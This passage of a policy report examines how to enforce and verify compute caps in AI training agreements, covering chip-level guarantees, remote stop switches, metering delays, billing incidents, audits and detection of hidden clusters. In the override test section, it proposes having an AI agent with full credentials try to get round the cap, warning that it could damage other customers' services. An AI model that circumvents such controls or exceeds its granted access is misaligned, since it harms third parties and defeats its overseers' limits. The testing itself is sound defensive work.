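Ansari compares three ways to build the counter. The cheapest would use the performance counters in existing chips such as the H100, but chipmakers designed these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so he considers this option the weakest against a determined customer. James Petrie's design would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each checking the licence. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area but would have no protective enclosure. The third option,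 a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, would be easier to protect but would create a single point of failure.

This last option is the basis of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can inspect all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The processor could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree on changes. A private contract could similarly require both the provider and the beneficiary to approve changes.

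FlexHEGs could also track the total computing used to train a model, which account-based caps cannot do because providers struggle to tell which jobs contributed to the same model. A guarantee processor could attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. The next processor would add its own work, and the final receipt would give the total for the finished model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a customer could hide earlier computing by training a model partly elsewhere and bringing in the result as ordinary data. The paper suggests logging the amount and hash of all outside data. The log would show that data came in, but not how much computing had produced it, so someone would still have to investigate large or unexplained files.

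Estimates of readiness vary widely. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that developers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research and development, his category for plausible designs without working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely enough. He adds that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor would reduce performance. Ansari's assessment is the safer basis for planning because it is more recent and he is not proposing his own design. Parties to a twelve-month agreement signed now should not expect to use this hardware.

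Restricted links between groups of chips may be available sooner. They limit how many chips can work efficiently on one training run, but do not count FLOP. Scher and Thiergart believe that their design, with 128 chips in each group, needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. At 40% utilisation, one group would take more than six years to do 10²⁵ FLOP.

This protection works only if the groups cannot train together, and developers are learning to train with slower connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research at Google DeepMind in which distributed training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. They conclude that restricted links will probably become less useful and recommend combining them with a count of total compute. A data centre can install slower cables quickly, but someone has to check that nobody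 replaces them. Limits built into the chips would be harder to undo but would take years to introduce.

### The risks of a remote switch

If the provider's control plane breaks down, it cannot renew the current block, and the 20,000 chips stop even though the customer has plenty of allowance left. Letting them continue without a renewal would avoid this, but would also give the customer a reason to cause a breakdown.

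Longer blocks are a better solution. With 24-hour blocks, a cluster could keep running through an outage of several hours without exceeding the cap, because the control plane would already have deducted the time. Each block would tie up about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7% of the allowance. The provider would also take longer to react if, for example, it discovered that the customer was training on undeclared machines elsewhere. It could keep the right to end a block early in such cases.

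The switch can also trip because the usage count is wrong. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user of Google's developer forum reported that the Gemini API had refused requests for about 15 hours, citing a spending cap, although the account page showed spending at less than half the cap. Nobody has confirmed the cause. A similar error in the running case would idle 20,000 chips for 15 hours, wasting $600,000 in rent at $2 per accelerator-hour. The customer therefore needs a fast way to dispute the count, and the provider and the beneficiary each need someone on duty who can approve a restart.

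*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that switching off a whole chip is too drastic, because not every threat requires a complete halt and other work on the same system would stop too. It proposes slowing AI work when necessary instead. In a compute-use agreement, the provider could gradually withdraw machines as the customer approached the cap, so that an error would do less damage and be easier to notice before everything stopped.

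Control of the switch also gives its holder bargaining power. A licensor could refuse to approve a justified restart until the customer paid more, or a government could order the provider to stop a foreign developer for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A large customer can also put pressure on the provider by threatening to leave unless it raises the cap. Requiring two approvals for an increase protects against pressure on the provider alone, but it also makes it easier for the beneficiary to obstruct. The parties therefore need to agree in advance when the beneficiary must consent.

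FlexHEGs could give whoever issues their firmware updates the power to disable chips by withholding updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could block a chip that has not installed an update for, say, three months. They try to limit such powers by keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also discuss designating some workloads as permanently allowed.

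Finally, an attacker could steal the credentials that operate the switch. The two-signature requirement would make it harder to raise the cap, but the attacker might still be able to stop the machines. Providers can limit the damage by using different credentials for each customer and requiring two employees to approve any stop that the count does not trigger automatically.

These dangers are greater with hardware switches than with provider-run caps. A cloud company can already cut off its customers, so a cap in its control plane adds little to the risk of an unwanted shutdown. A switch in every chip would extend that risk to machines that customers own and run themselves, and one security flaw could affect all chips of the same design. For rented computing, a provider-run cap with two approvals is the better choice for now.

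### An override test

Before relying on the cap, the verifier should test whether the customer can bypass it. It could set up a test account with eight H100s and a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP, counted at the chips' peak rate. The chips would reach the cap in about three and a half hours, and the customer's most senior administrator would then try to keep them running.

| Attempt | What should happen |
|---|---|
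| Raise, lift or delete the cap with the customer's highest credentials | The control plane refuses |
| Move the test account to another billing account or organisation | The cap and the amount already used move with it, or the move fails |
| Open another account through a subsidiary | The new account has no allowance of its own |
| Start a long job just before the cap | The job stops when its block ends |
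| Restart from a checkpoint under a new name | The control plane refuses |
| Disconnect the meter or turn the machines back on directly | The machines stop when their block ends and cannot restart |
| Ask the provider's support staff for an emergency increase | The staff cannot apply it without the beneficiary's signature |

The verifier should repeat the attempts with an AI agent that has all the customer's credentials and an instruction to finish the job. An agent may combine permissions in ways an administrator would not think of. The parties have to agree beforehand on which systems the agent may touch, because it could damage other customers' services while looking for a way around the cap.

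The cap fails if the chips exceed it in any of these attempts. It also fails if the beneficiary's copy of the log omits an attempt to change it, because the same gap could hide a successful change later. An AWS spend limit or a Google Cloud spend cap would fail at the first attempt in the table, because the customer can lift or remove it. The Google Cloud cap would also fail at the second.

The verifier should also test an authorised increase, signed by both parties, and measure how long the machines take to restart. It then has to confirm that the customer's main accounts have the same settings as the test account. It also has to repeat the test whenever the provider changes its control plane or the customer moves to a different type of service.

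## Allowing for the delay between use and measurement

A cap that the customer cannot change may still take effect too late. If the provider learns of the customer's use only some time afterwards, the machines keep running past the cap until the recorded use reaches it. This metering delay causes overshoot, which is use beyond the cap before the machines stop. The control plane in the previous section avoids most overshoot by deducting each six-hour block before work starts. Commercial spending limits generally stop machines only after their use has been counted, so a provider that adapts one has to allow for the delay.

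### Five stages of delay

The delay has five stages. The machines record their use, the provider collects the records, its systems calculate a new total, a person or program determines that the total has reached the cap, and the provider stops the jobs.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, the early stages alone can take more than a day. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* says Azure services report usage at different intervals, and the data typically becomes available within 8 to 24 hours. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets, Azure then compares costs with the budget every 24 hours and normally sends any alert email within an hour. If each step takes the longest of these times, the email arrives 49 hours after the use.

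The email does not stop the machines, so the last two stages depend on whoever reads it. If it arrives at midnight on Saturday night and nobody opens it until nine on Monday morning, the decision stage alone adds 33 hours.

Stopping can also be slow, because some spending caps let work in progress finish. The delay hardly matters for a chatbot's answer, which takes seconds, but a training run can last for weeks. Google's *Billing*, its guide to paying for Gemini models, warns that batch jobs and agent sessions may run past a project's cap. In the forum post *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user reports that a research agent apparently kept working for over 92 hours after it seemed to have failed. The user says the bill was €138 over a cap of €8.

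### How large the overshoot can be

A simple formula gives the largest possible overshoot:

Overshoot ≤ maximum rate of use × total delay

The 20,000 chips in the running case do 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, and the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP. A ten-minute delay in measurement lets them exceed the cap by about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.05%. A one-day delay raises the excess to 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6.8%. If the provider checks only the monthly invoice, the cluster can do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the 30 days between checks, twice the cap.

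The percentages don't change if the provider counts every chip at its peak speed against the higher cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the rate and the cap both rise by the same factor.

The formula must use the highest rate that the customer could reach, not the customer's recent average. If the customer could rent another 20,000 chips on the last day, the beneficiary would lose 13.7% of the cap to a day's delay. The formula must also use the maximum delay, but providers mostly publish typical figures.

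### Delays that providers publish

AWS updates its budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. This interval adds to the delay between use and billing, for which AWS gives no maximum. Google's project caps for Gemini have a delay of around ten minutes.

| Tool | Published delay | Overshoot if the running cluster stopped at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini project cap | About 10 minutes | 0.05% of the cap |
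| AWS budget | Up to 12 hours between updates, plus the billing delay | At least 3.4%, after a 12-hour interval |
| Google Cloud billing report | Usually within a day, sometimes longer | 6.8% after one day |
| Azure budget | Up to 49 hours before the email | 14% |

None of these tools is designed to stop a rented training cluster, so the percentages only show how the same delays would affect one.

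For certain services, Google Cloud estimates spending from list prices, ignoring discounts, because this is faster than calculating the actual charge. The estimate errs on the high side, as does a compute count that assumes peak speed, so the spending cap may stop a customer early but is less likely to stop one late. For other services, the cap depends on the ordinary billing data, which arrives later.

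The customer usually pays for whatever it uses during the delay. Google holds users responsible for overages in the ten minutes before a Gemini project cap takes effect, and Google Cloud has the same policy for its spend caps. AWS may absorb the cost of some use during the delay under its newer spend limits. It promises that a customer's bill will stay within the limit, and when a customer reactivates a paused project, AWS takes into account "any usage that was not charged".

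That would help a customer worried about its bill but not the licensor, because the chips would have exceeded the cap even though the invoice showed spending within it. The licensor therefore needs the usage record as well as the bill.

### Two surprise bills in 2026

In February 2026, somebody used a compromised API key, a credential that lets programs call an online service, to run Gemini models on the account of a small software firm in Mexico. The firm normally spent $180 a month but was charged $82,314 in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that Google considered customers responsible for securing their keys and, according to the firm, had not offered to reduce the bill.

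The account had no effective cap. Google introduced project caps for Gemini a month later, and Tom's Hardware mentions only request quotas and budget alerts as tools that developers could have used. Metering delay was a minor problem by comparison. The charges averaged about $1,700 an hour, so a cap with a ten-minute delay would have allowed roughly $290 in charges beyond its limit.

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, received the other bill in April. An attacker found a web service he had published months earlier and sent more than 60,000 requests through it. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* puts the total at A$25,673, or about US$18,391. Davies had set a budget of A$10, but it was only a warning, according to Mein-MMO's *He went to sleep normally*. By the time he saw an alert the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to his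 card. Another A$15,000 in charges came through while he talked to Google's support staff, possibly for requests the attacker had made hours before. Google reportedly waived the bill.

Accounts differ on whether Davies also had a hard cap. The Tom's Hardware headline mentions a $1,400 spending cap, while the article says Google applied a $2,000 limit to his account. highload.tech's *Прокинувся в боргах*, a later Ukrainian report, says he set a hard limit of $1,400 himself. The two figures may well be the same limit, because A$2,000 was worth about US$1,430 at the article's exchange rate.

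Whoever set the cap, Google raised the account's limit during the attack by automatically moving the account to its next tier when spending passed $1,000. The limit in that tier is between $20,000 and $100,000. The attacker's own spending helped the account qualify for it.

Like Google, Microsoft raises limits this way. Abody (2026), in *Microsoft Azure AI foundry*, quotes an email in which Microsoft says it will automatically move an account to a higher quota tier unless the customer declines. The overshoot formula assumes a fixed cap, so a provider that adapts such a product for a compute agreement has to switch off automatic increases.

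### What these bills reveal about training clusters

Both incidents involved small accounts that paid for requests to Google's models. They are good evidence that alerts don't stop use and that a provider's own software can raise a limit, but they don't help much in estimating how quickly a provider could stop 20,000 rented chips.

One forum post, *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend Became a £11,550 Google Cloud Bill*, does concern training. Google later reduced the developer's bill to £2,888. This is again one person's account, and the job was tiny compared with the running case. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, so their cost would reach Davies's bill in 28 minutes and the Mexican firm's in about two hours.

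Billing delays probably overstate how long a provider would need to meter a cluster. Microsoft may take up to 72 hours after a billing period ends to finalise a bill, which has to reflect prices, discounts and corrections. A count at peak speed doesn't depend on prices or discounts. But billing delays also leave out the time needed to save a checkpoint and shut down thousands of connected machines, which the parties have to measure themselves.

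### Reserving allowance before a job starts

The nearest commercial equivalent to the six-hour blocks is Google's prepaid credit for Gemini. A customer buys credit, and when the balance reaches zero, every API key linked to the billing account stops working. The customer can turn on automatic top-ups and set a monthly limit on them.

Prepaid credit is still not a true reservation, because Google deducts the cost of each request after use, usually within minutes. Google warns that a balance can become negative if its systems cut off service too late. The monthly limit also doesn't cover credit that the customer buys manually. A compute cap would need to deduct each request from the allowance before the request runs, and count every addition to the allowance, however the customer obtained it.

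Reservation prevents overshoot but makes some of the allowance temporarily unavailable, which is a smaller problem. If a job on the running cluster crashes one hour into a six-hour block, the customer cannot use the FLOP reserved for the remaining five hours elsewhere until the provider confirms that the machines have stopped. Counted at peak, this is about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.4% of the cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵.

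Short, renewable allowances reduce the amount tied up and also catch unattended jobs. The research agent that apparently ran for 92 hours would have needed 15 renewals of a six-hour allowance. A control plane that deducted the cost of each block in advance would have refused a renewal once the €8 ran out.

### Limiting speed and metering more often

A limit on the number of chips also reduces overshoot, because overshoot depends on the rate of use as well as the delay. With a fixed maximum of 20,000 chips, the customer cannot double its rate of use just before it reaches the cap. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) records that Google added spend-based rate limits to its Gemini documentation in June. Those limits vary with a customer's billing history.

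The provider can also shorten the delay by updating its count more often. Snowflake, a cloud data storage and analysis company, lets customers update their budgets every hour but warns that this uses more computing and costs more. For a cluster that costs $40,000 an hour, the cost of frequent metering would probably be negligible.

### Calculating a safety margin

With a safety margin, the provider begins to stop the machines before the count reaches the cap. Google Cloud advises customers to set their spend caps slightly below their absolute limit. Vercel's *Spend Management* gives web-hosting customers similar advice, because Vercel checks spending only every few minutes and may pause a project several minutes late.

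Suppose the provider in the running case counts use after the fact and guarantees that the five stages will take no more than 60 minutes in total, including 30 minutes to save a checkpoint and stop. At its peak rate, the cluster would use about 7.1 × 10²² FLOP in that hour. Suppose also that records covering up to 0.5% of the cap may arrive late or need correction, which adds 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP.

Margin = 7.1 × 10²² + 1.25 × 10²³ ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

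This margin is 0.8% of the cap, so the provider would begin the stop at about 2.48 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer could lose up to 2.8 hours of a 14.6-day run. If the five stages took a full day, the margin would grow to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the customer could lose almost 26 hours, so the customer also benefits from fast metering.

With six-hour reservations, the provider needs a much smaller margin, mainly for corrections and for timers that stop the machines a little late.

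### When the meter fails

All these calculations assume that records keep arriving. If they stop, a poorly designed system may treat the missing data as zero use and let the cluster run indefinitely. An agreed maximum delay, such as 60 minutes, is of little use unless exceeding it triggers a response. The provider should therefore treat the meter as failed whenever its newest record is older than that maximum.

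When the meter fails, the provider can often protect the beneficiary without stopping every chip immediately. It can freeze the number of chips and assume that they all run at peak speed until the meter recovers. If 10% of the allowance is left, the cluster would take 35 hours to use it up, so it can safely run through a four-hour outage. If 1% is left, it would take only 3.5 hours, so the provider must stop the cluster before the outage ends. The provider begins the stop when the assumed total reaches the cap minus the safety margin. Once the meter recovers, the provider replaces the assumed figures with the recorded ones.

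This method depends on the provider knowing how many chips are running. If the allocation record has failed as well, the provider should refuse to renew any allowance, so that the machines stop at the end of their current block.

Some failures are harder to notice because no error appears. According to Collab365's *Microsoft wipes Copilot spending alerts after Cost Management update*, an update in August 2026 cleared the spending alerts that companies had set for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and administrators had to create them again. A compute cap could disappear in the same way, so the provider's systems should regularly send the beneficiary the current cap, the total used and the time of the newest record. If a message is missing or shows a different cap, the beneficiary knows something is wrong.

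### The cost of a false stop

Heaton describes a spending cap as a choice between two failures, stopping the service or letting the bill grow. He would stop an experiment but keep a busy online shop running. A training run is more like the experiment because it can resume from a checkpoint, but stopping it by mistake is still expensive.

If a faulty meter stops the cluster two hours after its last checkpoint and the machines take an hour to restart, the customer loses three hours of computing, worth $120,000 in rent. If the provider instead let the cluster run for an extra hour while checking the count, usage would exceed the cap by at most 0.28%. Most licensors could probably accept that once, but not if the customer could trigger the extra hour repeatedly. The parties could allow one extra hour per period and deduct any overshoot from the next allowance.

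AWS requires each spend limit to be at least $20 or a conservative estimate of the customer's likely spending, whichever is higher, so that normal variation is unlikely to pause the project. A similar minimum would defeat the purpose of a compute agreement, in which the beneficiary may want a cap below what the customer would otherwise use. It is better to make false stops rare with accurate counts and to limit the work lost with frequent checkpoints.

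### A timed drill

The override test in the previous section checks whether the machines stop, and a timed drill measures how long they take. The verifier uses a test account with eight H100s and synchronises its clock with the provider's. It records when actual use passes a small cap and when each of the five stages ends. During the drill, the provider counts use after the fact, because reserving it in advance would hide the delay.

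An illustrative result might look like this:

| Stage | Maximum allowed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Recording use | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Collecting records | 15 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Calculating the total | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Deciding to stop | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Stopping the jobs | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |

The total is within the guarantee, but collection took too long. If the other stages had used all the time they were allowed, the machines would have stopped seven minutes late. The provider should fix the collection system or the parties should increase the margin.

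The verifier should repeat the drill at night, on a weekend and at the end of a month, when billing systems may be busiest, and base the margin on the slowest result. It should also disconnect the meter during one run to check that the provider notices the missing records and does not count them as zero. Eight chips can stop much faster than 20,000, so the parties need at least one drill on the full cluster. They can schedule it just after a checkpoint so that the customer loses little work.

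## Checking use without relying on the customer's reports

A cap that stops the machines on time can still fail if the computing used was counted incorrectly. A developer that says it kept to 10²⁵ FLOP of training is making three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the provider supplied no more than a certain amount of computing, that the developer used it for the declared purposes, and that the records cover all the relevant machines.

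Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

### Auditing the amount supplied

The compute provisioning audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose for export controls starts from the provider's records and has four steps.

1. The provider collects the logs of which chips it allocated, along with billing or usage records for the same period. It adds measurements of utilisation or power draw if it has them, and links every record to the customer's unique identifier.
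2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the formula given earlier.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed.
4. It sends the totals and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors.

The result depends heavily on the identifiers, so the verifier needs a list of the ones that the aggregation rule places under the same cap. Avellar and Grunewald propose customer checks that could help supply this list by recording parent companies, beneficial owners and shareholdings. But they warn that automated screening can miss a hidden owner if its data are old or incomplete.

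A more serious weakness is that the provider carries out all four steps, so the outside reviewer receives a finished calculation. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods require some trust in companies that could falsify documents. In a private agreement, the verifier could instead take a read-only copy of the raw logs, repeat the calculation, and compare a few randomly chosen days with the machines' start and stop records.

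Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that could be ready in about a year, but the Bureau has no accreditation system for auditors yet. They also consider the audit relatively invasive and suggest auditing only customers whose use exceeds a set level.

### A worked reconciliation

Suppose the provider's allocation log shows that the developer in the running case had 20,000 H100-class chips for 350 hours in a 30-day month. That is 7 million accelerator-hours, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP counted at peak, which uses the whole cap. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the invoice should come to $14 million. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 such chips at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt each, so the electricity meter should show roughly 7,000 megawatt-hours (MWh).

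If all three records agree, the verifier has good evidence of the amount supplied at that site. The table shows what mismatches could mean.

| Finding | Possible innocent cause | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Log shows 7 million hours, invoice 6 million | Refunds or promotional credits | Free computing that a cap based on billing data would miss |
| Log shows 6 million hours, invoice 7 million | Customer paid for machines it never received | Someone removed entries from the log |
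| Log and invoice show 7 million hours, meter 9,000 MWh | Idle servers or another tenant | Up to 2 million unrecorded accelerator-hours |
| Log and invoice show 7 million hours, meter 4,000 MWh | Chips were mostly idle | Some of the listed chips are running at another site |

A million missing accelerator-hours would amount to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak, or 14% of the cap, so the verifier should ask about even fairly small differences between the log and the invoice.

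Electricity use is harder to interpret. The extra 2,000 MWh in the third row could represent 28% of the cap, but the cluster was also idle for 370 hours that month. If idle servers draw a quarter of their normal power, they would have used 1,850 MWh, which would explain almost all of the excess. Small training runs are even harder to detect this way. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model. This averages 150 kilowatts, less than 1% of what the example cluster draws.

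Hourly power readings would help more than a monthly total. If the cluster drew 20 megawatts on a night when the log shows no jobs, that would be more power than idle servers could use.

The comparison is also more reliable if the records come from different organisations. A provider that wanted to hide use could alter both its log and its invoices, but it would find it harder to also change the electricity company's readings, the bank's records of the customer's payments and the chip maker's delivery records.

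### Usage patterns and declared jobs

The provider can check what the customer used the chips for by looking for the usage patterns of large training runs described earlier. Ansari adds two signals: how heavily each machine uses its memory, and the proportion of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, since AI work consists largely of such operations.

Classifiers that use these measurements achieved the 95% accuracy mentioned earlier. Even at that accuracy, they would produce many false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so almost three quarters of the alarms would be false.

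According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer splits training between providers. He also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying jobs from power use would be difficult against a determined state, but possibly feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code. The verifier could then run known jobs on the same machines and learn what their power use looks like.

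Classification is therefore most useful for choosing which jobs to examine. The verifier can compare the measurements with a specific statement in the job register described earlier. If the customer has declared that a group of machines is serving users, but the machines exchange heavy traffic with each other for two weeks and send almost nothing to the internet, the verifier has good reason to ask for more evidence.

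### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can test a declared training run by repeating part of it. Ansari describes this approach, which Jia and colleagues introduced as "proof-of-learning" and Yonadav Shavit later adapted for regulators.

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and records which data it used since the last one.
2. It immediately sends the verifier a hash of each checkpoint, so that it cannot invent a different history later.
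3. After the run, the verifier chooses a few intervals at random.
4. A trusted computer loads the checkpoint from the start of each interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the results match, the verifier knows that the developer did the work it declared in those intervals, and can measure how much computing it took. Repeating 1% of the example run would take about 70,000 accelerator-hours and cost $140,000 at $2 an hour. The verifier has to allow for small rounding differences between chips or remove them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites Verde, a system that fixes the order of calculations so that language models produce identical results on several types of Nvidia chip.

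The main obstacle is finding a place to do it. The trusted computer needs the developer's weights, data and code, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call the need for infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and Ansari says the method still needs research and development. It might be easier for two companies than for two governments, because the companies could agree on an auditor and a locked room in the provider's data centre.

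Re-running also tests only the jobs the developer declares. A secret run leaves no checkpoint to compare, so the verifier still needs the count of unexplained chip-hours described earlier.

### Evidence from the network

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to record all the work on a group of AI machines without revealing it. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, would sit on the links into and out of the group. They would convert the traffic into hashes and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer would keep the traffic itself and a list of the jobs it belonged to.

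Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to bring the matching traffic into an isolated computing room inside the data centre. Computers there would check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the computation and report only whether it followed the rules. If the developer could not produce matching data, it would fail the check.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The room would contain at least three separate systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result would leave the room unless the systems agreed on it. The fast chips that repeat the work would never receive the developer's claimed answer, so they could not copy it.

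Random checks can deter cheating even if they cover little of the work. Cankaya's condition is that the chance of detection, multiplied by the cost of being caught, must exceed the expected gain. If a breach would be worth $20 million to the developer and getting caught would cost it $100 million, the chance of detection has to be above 20%. If 1% of the records are false and every false record fails when sampled, 23 random checks are enough to exceed that. A failed check could also result from a hardware fault or software bug, so the parties need an agreed way to investigate before anyone alleges a breach.

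Cankaya, whose proposal is still a working draft, wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Some components are already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its network in Frankfurt. But researchers still have to establish what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, and whether simple optical splitters work on the fastest links.

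The links inside a cluster are particularly important for a training limit. Network taps around a few hundred chips can capture the questions sent to a finished model and its answers. To monitor a large training run, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle the much faster traffic on its internal links.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage patterns | 95%, but untested against disguise | Low, because providers already collect most of the data | Usable with cooperative customers |
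| Declared jobs | None, because a declaration needs other evidence | Mainly paperwork | Usable now |
| Sampled re-running | No rate reported | About 1% of the run's cost to repeat 1% of it, plus a secure site | Needs research and development |
| Network evidence | No rate reported | Goal of less than 10% of hardware cost | Working draft |

### Totals or individual jobs?

Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of computing used for inference, would not be enough to prevent covert AI development by rival states. Such states might agree to use only approved models, or to ban fraud and covert influence campaigns. A prohibited use might take no more computing than a permitted one, so a total would not reveal it. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every job.

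This argument is convincing for rules about what a model does, but much weaker for a contract that limits only the amount of compute used. The exception is a contract that exempts inference, because the verifier must then be able to tell whether the exempt jobs really were inference, and can't do that from the total compute used.

The designs also differ in whom they expect the parties to trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. It described two routes, one using security features already built into some AI chips and the other using new network hardware that produces hashes, as in Cankaya's design. Both require a neutral data centre that all parties have inspected. The Machine Intelligence Research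 Institute report by Scher and Thiergart, reissued in 2025, found that most of its methods needed years of research, but that inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology.

Cankaya takes the network route and drops the requirement for chips that everyone trusts, because rival governments are unlikely to believe that a commercial vendor can resist state pressure. A licensor and a developer that both already buy from Nvidia have less reason to worry about this, so the chips' existing security features may be the easier option for them.

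The newer work doesn't justify much more optimism about timing. Ansari still finds that the methods treaties would need most are the least mature. Harack and colleagues thought hardware outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, but they saw many open questions about the cost and difficulty of using it at scale.

### Hiding the content but not the chips

These security features, called confidential computing, keep a customer's code and data encrypted or isolated while a chip works on them, so that even the cloud company cannot read them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer versions of these features.

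When a customer uses confidential computing, the provider still has to assign it particular machines, keep them powered, connect them and send a bill. The provider can therefore count compute use as if every chip ran at peak speed, and stop the machines when the total reaches the cap, without seeing any code. But it can no longer inspect the code to learn what a job is for, even if the contract allows inspection.

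The same technology can replace some of that lost evidence. The chip can produce a signed statement of which program it ran. Harack and colleagues explain that two parties could approve a program together, run it on private data and see only the result. A developer might use such a program to prove that a job was inference without revealing the model.

Whether this works for large training runs depends on the hardware generation. Ansari cites a 2025 finding by Petrie and colleagues that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spanning several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. He also notes repeated security flaws in SGX, Intel's older form of confidential computing for ordinary processors. The verifier should therefore test the exact configuration the customer uses rather than rely on the product name.

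### Finding machines that the records leave out

Even a perfect audit of one cluster does not show whether the customer used another. The verifier can start with an inventory of the serial numbers in a known data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors physically check a random sample and compare it with rack inventories and the quantities reported to the government. Export-control inspectors mainly look for missing chips, but a verifier of a compute limit also has to look for extra chips that the provider never entered in its allocation system.

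Serial numbers alone can mislead inspectors because they can be copied. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of everyone who accompanies them and confirm that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

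If 200 of the 20,000 chips in the running case were replicas, testing 300 chips at random would find at least one replica about 95% of the time. Replicas would matter for a compute limit because the real chips could be working elsewhere, outside the provider's count.

Ansari considers physical inspections usable now, but they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Video inspections are cheaper, but a company could fake the video with AI, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors give staff unpredictable instructions during the call. They also propose asking the owner to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. This should not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace chips because of faults, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 chips.

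Finding an unknown site is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is large. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

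The 20,000-chip cluster would therefore be visible from space, but a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips might not be. A cluster of that size could use up the customer's entire allowance in 58 days, as could each of the four research teams in the earlier example. Koopmanschap and Barten think detecting hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get lower. They warn that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters.

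A private licensor has no intelligence agency, but it can ask the customer's staff about other sites and providers, and protect anyone who reports one. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for many kinds of agreement. They suit this problem well because the engineers who train a model know where it ran, even if the site is small.

### Who checks the provider

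Apart from inspections and outside records, most of these checks depend on the provider's honesty. That honesty is hardest to assume when the provider is also the customer or the customer's affiliate, as Microsoft would be if it metered its own training under its agreement with OpenAI.

The reconciliation loses one of its three records when a cloud company supplies its own AI team. The company might not invoice the team, and even if it does, no money leaves the group. The auditor therefore has to examine the whole site, including chips that the company never rented to anyone.

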